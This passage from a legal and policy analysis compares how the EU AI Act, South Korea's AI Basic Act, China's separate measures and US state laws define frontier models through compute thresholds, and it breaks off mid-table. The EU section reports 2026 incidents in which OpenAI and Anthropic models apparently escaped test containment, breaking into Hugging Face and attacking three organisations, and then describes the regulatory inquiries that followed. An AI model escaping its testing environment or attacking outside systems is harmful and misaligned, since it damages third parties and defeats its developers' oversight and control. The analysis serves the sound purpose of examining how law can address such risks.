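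A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work longer on each answer, try several times or use tools such as a web browser. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that computes more when it is used. None of the thresholds it reviews imposes any duty based on that later computation.

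Legislators could not easily add the compute used to run a model to the training compute counted toward the threshold. The amount depends on the user and the task, so a model might be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. It also keeps growing after release, whereas a developer has to know its duties beforehand. Lowering the threshold can compensate for more efficient pre-training, but one number still can't represent several kinds of computation that contribute so differently to capability.

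### Compute as a first filter

Like *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, with later tests used to determine what precautions each model needs. The filter has to work early, and compute is known early enough, whereas developers can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

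Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Proponents also argued that the threshold was hard to evade, because a developer who used less compute would generally get a weaker model. That argument was stronger in 2024, before reasoning training became widespread.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in 2026 that no government had an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report, so regulators still rely largely on developers' own figures. Those figures should be hard to dispute if cloud providers can check them against their own records.

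Critics mostly object that the threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. That burden is fairly light if a developer only has to notify the government and run some tests before a harmless model is cleared, but much heavier if crossing the threshold alone triggers audits and permanent controls.

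Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who practise at a corporate law firm, worry that developers will stop training just short of a threshold and release worse models as a result. Leading companies are unlikely to do this, because frontier compute is growing fivefold a year and they would quickly fall behind their competitors. It is more plausible for a smaller developer whose planned model would only just cross the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still want some kind of bright line, because they think a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty.

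When a compute threshold is used as a filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one, because later tests examine only the models the threshold catches and can clear the harmless ones.

### Other ways to define the frontier

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger than compute, and a definition based on them would not go out of date when training became cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop such a definition and update it regularly. But the test results would come too late for rules on security during training. Somebody would also have to test models that the law does not yet cover, or the definition would depend on developers volunteering their results.

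A developer's revenue is easier to establish than compute or capability, avoids arguments over which operations to count, and identifies companies that can afford the duties. But it doesn't measure the danger of a particular model, and a new company with billions in investment and no sales could train a very dangerous one. Spending on a training run is more closely tied to the model, but a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger runs as hardware gets cheaper, as SB 1047's would have. The number of users indicates how widely a failure could spread, but nobody knows it before release.

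"Effective compute" adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms, so in principle it would correct the second kind of ageing. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Published estimates of efficiency gains range from twofold to sixtyfold a year, so a developer and a regulator could defend very different results.

Legislators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would add a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number crossing a fixed threshold keeps rising. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and after a year of fivefold growth it would be 2.5 × 10²⁶. A new model trained with 10²⁶ operations would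 be covered in the first year and exempt in the second, however dangerous it was. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

Each criterion misses different models, so how a statute combines them matters as much as which ones it uses. A statute that covers any model meeting either a compute threshold or a capability test keeps the early warning that compute provides and lets regulators reach dangerous models below the threshold. Similarly, the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it has not reached 10²⁵ operations.

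## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It covers AI systems from hiring software to the largest language models, which makes it the best existing test of whether one broad statute can keep up with AI. Its main category was out of date before legislators finished drafting the Act, and they have already amended the Act once.

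### From intended uses to general-purpose models

The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use a provider described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, lists the proposal's levels of risk as unacceptable, high and limited. The proposal would ban governments from scoring citizens on their social behaviour. A company selling software to sort job applications would have heavy duties, while a chatbot provider would mainly have to tell people they were talking to a machine.

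This is how product safety law usually works, and it suits a lift or a pacemaker because the maker knows what the product is for. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same model can summarise a contract, rank job applicants and write malicious code, so its developer cannot say which risk level it belongs to. Under the 2021 text, a company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had most of the duties, although it had not trained the model and could not inspect it.

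OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. The next month, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added rules for "general purpose AI systems" to its version of the bill. The Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, instead regulated "foundation models". That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and asked for codes of conduct. A presidency note that the Council circulated during the negotiations contained the eventual compromise, which set some duties for every general-purpose model and more for models with systemic risks. By February 2024 the classification clause, then numbered *Article 52a* (2024), was close to its final wording.

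The published act therefore regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Legislators could add the chapter on general-purpose models fairly easily because the bill was still pending. If they had passed the 2021 text within eighteen months, the act would have had no rules for some of the decade's most important AI products, and they would have had to reopen it almost at once.

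### How article 51 classifies a model

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is classified under article 51 as having "systemic risk", article 55 also requires the provider to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

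Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators are to establish whether a model has these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The underlying test is relative, so a dangerous model can stop meeting it as better models appear.

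There was no agreed method for measuring such capabilities in 2024, so under article 51 a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, which knows much more about the model than the regulator does.

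The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the main test covers, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
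- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

The Commission could in principle use its power of designation to reach a distilled model that is dangerous despite its low training compute, but it would first have to learn about the model. Annex XIII also doesn't specify how much weight each criterion carries, and it sets a threshold only for the number of business users. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

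*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the act institutionalises uncertainty about these models instead of resolving it, because systemic risk is a flexible and uncertain legal category. This fairly describes the designation power, which resembles a general clause applied by a regulator. But the compute threshold makes up for much of this vagueness. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations knows it must prepare for the heavier duties, and only a developer below the threshold has to guess what the Commission will do.

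### Who can change the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Its examples of developments that could require a change are algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it. The reference to the state of the art favours raising the threshold.

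The Commission has a clear power to add other metrics, which the American officials who had to use MTOPS lacked. It is less certain that the Commission could drop training compute altogether, because article 51 does not mention replacing it.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. Each has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. Either can block the change alone, the Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. This takes three to six months from adoption. An American president needed about as long to raise the notification level for computers under the 1997 act, but Congress could stop the change only by passing a law.

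The legislators granted the power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on its use nine months before that period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke it at any time. This is much weaker than a sunset clause, because the power lapses only if the Parliament or the Council acts.

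### The code of practice

Article 55 states its duties in a few lines and does not specify which tests are enough or how a company should decide that a risk is acceptable. Most of that detail is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a separate European Commission document that independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and civil society. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the act, not a code in the legal sense used here.

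The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the act's deadline. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign this chapter promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance what levels of risk they will accept, test their models against those levels and send the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

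Detail in such a document is easier to update, because no legislature has to vote on a new testing method, but it is also less binding. A company that does not sign must still obey article 55 but can propose its own way of doing so. Signing is not a complete defence, because according to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards give a company the legal presumption that it complies. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

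### The dispute over 10²⁵

According to an unofficial copy of the European Commission's questions and answers on the act, the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies developed at the time. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold.

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), who reported on the act for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. They wanted a rebuttal mechanism as well, although article 52 already has one for exceptional cases. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

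The Commission did not change the compute threshold that autumn. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the note gave low priority to the criteria for designating models. Two months later Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to exceed it.

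The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission's published summaries of two November meetings do not mention a change. At one meeting, national representatives discussed AI incidents and the automation of AI research (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). At the other, the scientific panel planned its work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

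The procedure did not cause the delay. If the Commission had adopted a delegated act in September 2025 and neither the Parliament nor the Council had objected, the new threshold could have applied before the end of the year. The Commission had to choose between keeping the rules predictable for developers who plan their training runs long in advance and keeping them current. It also had no deadline. As adopted in 2024, the act requires a yearly check of the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses but not of the compute threshold. California's law at least requires an annual recommendation on its definition.

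Delay in raising the threshold burdens companies that the act no longer needs to cover, but raising it could be worse for safety. At 10²⁶, for example, the presumption would no longer apply to most of the models on Epoch AI's list, including any dangerous ones among them. The Commission could bring those models back by designating them one at a time. It would make sense to settle the criteria for designation before raising the threshold, but the February note prioritized the threshold review and postponed the criteria.

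### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Legislators did amend other parts of the act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cobalt, *Digital omnibus on AI*). The regulation's main purpose was to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply six days later.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, so that companies would know what the act's general requirements meant in practice. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and they were still writing the rest. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

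*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, opposed a delay. On 19 November, the Commission proposed a delay. Its proposal tied the new dates to when the standards were ready, with a latest date for each group of systems. Legislators instead adopted those latest dates as fixed dates.

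| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines and other enforcement against their providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that some existing systems have until 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
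| High-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content | – | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus rewrote the definition of "safety component" and also dealt with products subject to two sets of rules. A new paragraph of article 2, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, allows the act's requirements for AI in regulated products to be limited where other EU product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must identify those cases by delegated act before 2 August 2027. This corrects a common problem with broad statutes, their overlap with specialised law already in force.

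In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. In her view, the act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not change what companies will eventually have to do. The act still sorts systems by intended use, and the Omnibus left the test for systemic risk unchanged. Businesses also had to prepare for rules that might not apply. LexisNexis reported that the Commission's approach to the delay had raised urgent questions and increased legal uncertainty.

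The Omnibus may also be evidence that a comprehensive law can be amended quickly. Legislators changed the act within two years of its entry into force and about eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. By comparison, the sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code took seventeen years to replace their mistaken rules on share certificates. The EU legislators also limited the damage from a chapter that was not ready without delaying the chapter on general-purpose models. A critic of large acts might have expected them to reopen both.

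Both readings are partly right, because how easy a law is to amend depends on what one wants to change. Almost everyone could see that companies could not follow standards that did not exist, and the August date forced a decision. Rewriting the risk categories would have reopened the compromises behind the act, and no deadline would have forced an agreement. The legislators passed an amending regulation, while the Commission did not use its much simpler power to change one number.

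### Models that are not on the market

Some of the act's most important categories are defined without numbers. Its duties generally apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. The term "placing on the market" comes from European product safety law and seems unlikely to become obsolete, because it does not depend on how a product works. But it rests on the assumption that a product becomes dangerous to the public only when somebody supplies it.

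That assumption failed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In both cases, outsiders were harmed by testing rather than by a product anyone had bought.

The act's wording appears to exclude such cases. Its definition of a general-purpose model, in *AI Act Documents*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 separately exempts research, testing and development before that point. It does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A model that escapes from a laboratory test fits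 that definition poorly.

There are also arguments that the duties begin before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use, and the reference to development would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Under recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, though the next sentence repeats the exclusion for research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run and count later versions built on that run as the same model. On that view, a company that has released one version is still bound by its duties if a different version caused the harm.

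This gives the Commission a reasonable case if the company has released some version of the model or later does so, but a much weaker one if it never does. A developer that judged its model too dangerous to sell, and kept it for its own research, could then have fewer duties under the act than one that sold it. The act has a quick procedure for correcting the threshold, but the Commission has no delegated power to rewrite the exemption. Closing this gap would therefore take another amending regulation, even though market placement may matter more than the threshold.

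Virkkunen has maintained that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The AI Office has acted cautiously on that view. In August it used its new powers for the first time by asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv reported the requests in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not learn which companies had received them.

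OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relied on a Euronews report. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether each breach had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

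Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites unnamed Bloomberg sources who said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it does proceed, there may be a further dispute over dates, because the duties had applied since August 2025 but OpenAI disclosed its breach in July 2026, before the Commission had the power to impose fines.

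### One rulebook and one supervisor

The act gives developers the same rules in all 27 member states. As an EU regulation, it applies directly, so national parliaments do not have to pass their own versions and a company does not have to check whether France and Poland define a general-purpose model differently. Developers subject to US state laws may face definitions that vary from state to state.

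Supervision of general-purpose models is just as centralised. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Without a central supervisor, several national authorities might have sent OpenAI separate questions about the same incident, and few would have had the expertise to judge the answers.

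The AI Office is small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge whether he is right. But making the law more coherent would not make up for a shortage of people who can test a frontier model.

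The rules for AI systems are less unified than those for models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcing them. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A chatbot from OpenAI and a similar one that a smaller company builds on OpenAI's model can therefore have different supervisors.

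The AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law in the world, but it does not contain all the EU rules that apply to ChatGPT. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which covers risks from how people use a service but not how a developer trains a model. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, concludes that neither law can replace the other. She wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments.

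Most of the benefit for frontier safety seems to come from having one law and one supervisor for the whole Union, and much less from covering hiring software and frontier models in the same act. The chapter on general-purpose models has its own definitions, starting dates and enforcement powers, and it kept its timetable when the high-risk rules were delayed. EU legislators could have passed it as a separate regulation under the same AI Office, and it would still have applied in every member state.

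## South Korea's framework act and China's separate measures

South Korea passed a single statute covering most of AI. China's government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, took it off two years later, and has kept regulating through separate measures. Unlike China's measures, South Korea's act has binding safety duties written specifically for frontier models. But when those duties came into force, the South Korean government believed that no model in the world was subject to them.

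### One article on frontier models

The AI Basic Act mixes industrial policy with regulation. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists articles on start-ups, data centres, research institutes and a presidential AI council, as well as companies' duties. Those duties cover generative AI, "high-impact" AI used in areas such as energy, hiring and lending, and "high-performance" AI, the Korean term for frontier systems.

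The frontier duties are in article 32. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science minister. These duties apply to systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that the statute leaves this amount to presidential decree.

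The decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure the ministry chose partly because American rules used it. The system must also use the most advanced AI technology and raise concern that it will broadly and seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A system has to meet all three conditions, according to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* ("Frontier AI comes under regulation").

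A model must meet all the conditions to be covered, so the two added ones can only narrow the law. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations is exempt however dangerous it is, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model individually. The condition about advanced technology is also relative, like the EU's main test, so a dangerous model could stop being covered as technology advances.

In January the science ministry said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). But Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used four to five times the threshold amount of compute. The ministry must either have doubted those estimates or thought that the models failed one of the other conditions. Developers would want to know which, because the compute threshold is the only condition that is a number they can check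 themselves.

### How quickly a decree can change

The ministry released its draft decree on 8 September 2025 and opened a 40-day formal consultation on 12 November. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

The first amendments to the enforcement decree were faster. The ministry published them on 21 May 2026, to take effect on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) ("Advance notice of amendments to the AI Basic Act's enforcement decree"). They dealt with public procurement and people who have difficulty using AI, and the compute threshold was still 10²⁶ in November. But the amendments suggest that the government could change the threshold in two to five months without a vote in the National Assembly. The EU's procedure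 takes three to six months from adoption.

A decree could not easily replace training compute as the metric, because the statute itself refers to it. The government could set a very low compute threshold, so that which systems qualified depended on the other two conditions. That would cover dangerous models trained with little computation, but it would also remove the only part of the test with a clear result for developers.

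### A year without penalties

The government promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not investigate or penalise companies. It may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions. Even afterwards, the fine is at most 30 million won (about $20,300), and a company pays only if it ignores an order to correct a violation. The minister can also order a company to suspend a service, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. For a large foreign developer, that is a much more serious threat than the fine.

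The duties already apply. In a column in 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* ("The unfamiliar name 'high-impact AI'"), the lawyer Lee Keun-woo reminds companies that the government has suspended the sanctions but not the obligations. The suspension gave companies time to learn the rules, but it also means that 2026 offers almost no evidence of how article 32 works, since no model was known to qualify and nobody was going to investigate if one did.

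### What companies found unclear

Most of the confusion in 2026 concerned other parts of the act. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* ("Gaps in interpretation throughout the AI Basic Act").

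A company must decide for itself whether a product is high-impact before offering it. In January officials described the category as fully automated systems in critical sectors and said that no domestic service belonged to it. Under the ministry's guidelines, the answer depends partly on how far a human actually intervenes. Lee concludes that a tool that ranks job applicants may well count as high-impact if the manager simply accepts its ranking. A company that had relied on the January description could easily have concluded that the same tool did not count.

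At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out a different problem, reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?") (김, 2026). The act's duties depend on "providing" AI. A bank that builds its own system to assess loan applications provides loans to its customers, not AI, so it could argue that the act does not apply. It would then not even have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. The EU's rules have a similar problem with models that a developer uses only internally, because they rely on a model being placed on the market.

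A law professor at Hanyang University, quoted by 조, wants the criteria for high-impact AI moved from ministry notices into the statute or a decree, so that companies can predict how the law will apply to them. But a mistake in a statute is slower and harder to fix than one in a notice, and the ministry is still learning which criteria work.

### Amending one act instead of passing many

The National Assembly has changed the act often. It passed the first substantive amendment on 30 December 2025, more than three weeks before the act took effect. An amendment on sharing training data from government projects followed in October 2026, according to 이 (2026) in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* ("AI Basic Act amendment passes").

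These amendments mostly promoted the use and development of AI. Proposals on severe risks were moving more slowly. Members introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("Around ten bills to amend the AI Basic Act") (안, 2026). One bill would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. In early August, seven of the nine bills were in committee and two were still open for public comment.

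The designation bill's sponsors argued that the act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for high-risk models, although Article 32 was meant to be one. These Assembly members saw a gap just over six months after Article 32 took effect, which suggests that they found little reassurance in a rule that covered no known model.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank sceptical of AI regulation, praised the industrial half of the act but warned that the regulatory half could undermine it. It criticised the broad definitions and called compute thresholds blunt. The 2026 amendments point to a different weakness of combining industrial policy and regulation in one act. Legislators agree on subsidies and data much more easily than on new duties, so frequent amendments can keep the rest of the act current while the safety provisions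 stay the same.

In November the government adopted the presidential council's framework, under which ministries are to amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. The framework is an attempt to prevent what Irti called decodification. Members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI legislation to begin with amending existing laws"). The framework makes exceptions for defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover, and possibly for urgent industrial matters such as data centres. It also allows quick new legislation if misuse of AI begins to endanger lives or rights and existing law cannot deal with it.

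### China's general law leaves the plan

The State Council, China's central government, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, among the bills it was preparing to submit to the national legislature's standing committee. The 2025 plan no longer listed it and referred only to legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, with no reason given for the change. China entered 2026 without a general AI law.

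China's regulators made AI rules without waiting for a framework act. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises the internet, issued four main sets of rules, usually with other ministries.

| Measure | In force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Algorithms that rank, recommend, filter or generate content, or assign work |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | 10 January 2023 | Techniques for generating or altering text, images, sound and video |
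| Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China |
| Measures on labelling | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content |

China changed its technical categories much faster than the EU did. Chinese regulators issued the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rules already covered generated text, but regulators had written them mainly with fake images and videos in mind. They published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final measures took effect in August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They also softened the draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final measures required companies to take effective steps to improve the data's quality.

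This speed has led to overlapping definitions. A public chatbot uses a content-generating algorithm under the first set of rules, deep synthesis under the second and generative AI under the third, and its provider may have to register both the algorithm and the service. The rules still have some of the coherence of a code, because one agency wrote most of them and reused its own terms. For example, three of the four measures place their heaviest duties on services able to influence public opinion or mobilise society.

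A technical document from February 2024 also gives developers more detailed instructions than the short measures do. It lists 31 kinds of risk in generated content and specifies how many test questions a company should use and what share of the answers must be acceptable. Developers can follow these instructions quite precisely, but it is harder to judge whether an answer is acceptable, since the first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values".

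### Scholars for and against a general law

Chinese legal scholars have published complete drafts of an AI law that the government has not passed. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in August 2023 and revised it in 2024. It would create a national AI authority and a "negative list" of risky products and services. Companies would need a permit for anything on the list but would only have to register other products. The authority would update the list, so regulating a new technical category would not require a new statute.

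A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its draft in March 2024. The draft places special duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, number of parameters or scale of use. Like South Korea's act, it specifies what to measure but leaves the thresholds to be set later.

Supporters of a general law argue that ministry rules are too weak a basis for regulating the whole field. Such rules rank below statutes and can impose only small fines, up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) under the provisions on recommendation algorithms. They also want one authority to coordinate the ministries, and a statute to settle matters that a ministry cannot settle alone, such as liability and the use of training data.

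Opponents think it is too early for a broad AI law because the technology is changing quickly. They argue that China's civil code and its statutes on personal information and data security already cover many of the harms, and that a broad law could burden Chinese companies while they are trying to catch up with American ones. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University, criticised the EU's AI Act in 2024 for imposing uniform risk categories on very different uses, and favoured rules designed for each setting.

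Ding's argument works well for hiring software or medical devices, where the danger depends on the use, but less well for frontier models, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous wherever someone can get hold of it. The argument about low-ranking rules is also weaker than it looks. Korea's fines are almost as small as China's even though they rest on a full statute, and Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market by refusing to register it.

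### Frontier risk in China

None of the four measures defines a frontier model. The registration and testing duties are binding, but they mostly concern the content a service provides to the public. The generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under those measures, a laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without having to test whether the model could escape control.

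China's national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Under this provision, in force since 1 January 2026, the state will support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a firmer legal basis for later rules but imposes no duties on developers.

China addresses frontier risk most directly in non-binding documents. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a more technical framework for frontier models, with "red lines" that a model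 must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Seventeen Chinese companies had also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

The standards committee revised its framework within a year, which no legislature has done with a definition of frontier AI. It could do so partly because the framework isn't binding, so companies have little reason to fight over it. To make the red lines binding, Chinese regulators would have to decide who tests a model and what happens if it fails. They could do that in a fifth separate measure without reviving the general law.

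## State laws in the United States

The three US states with frontier AI laws have nearly the same law, although each legislature writes its own and nobody is responsible for making them consistent. In China, one agency wrote most of the separate measures, which helped to keep their terms consistent. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble California's law in March 2026, before the act had taken effect. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026.

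### The shared text

All three acts cover frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains or begins to train a model above SB 53's compute threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which all three acts identify using SB 53's revenue test. That test includes affiliates' revenue.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. Legislators let the company choose its methods, but a state can fine it for breaking its own framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency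 the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, but they too must report critical safety incidents.

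These duties apply even if a company sells nothing, so it cannot avoid them by keeping a model for its own use, as it might under the EU's AI Act.

The table compares the texts in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
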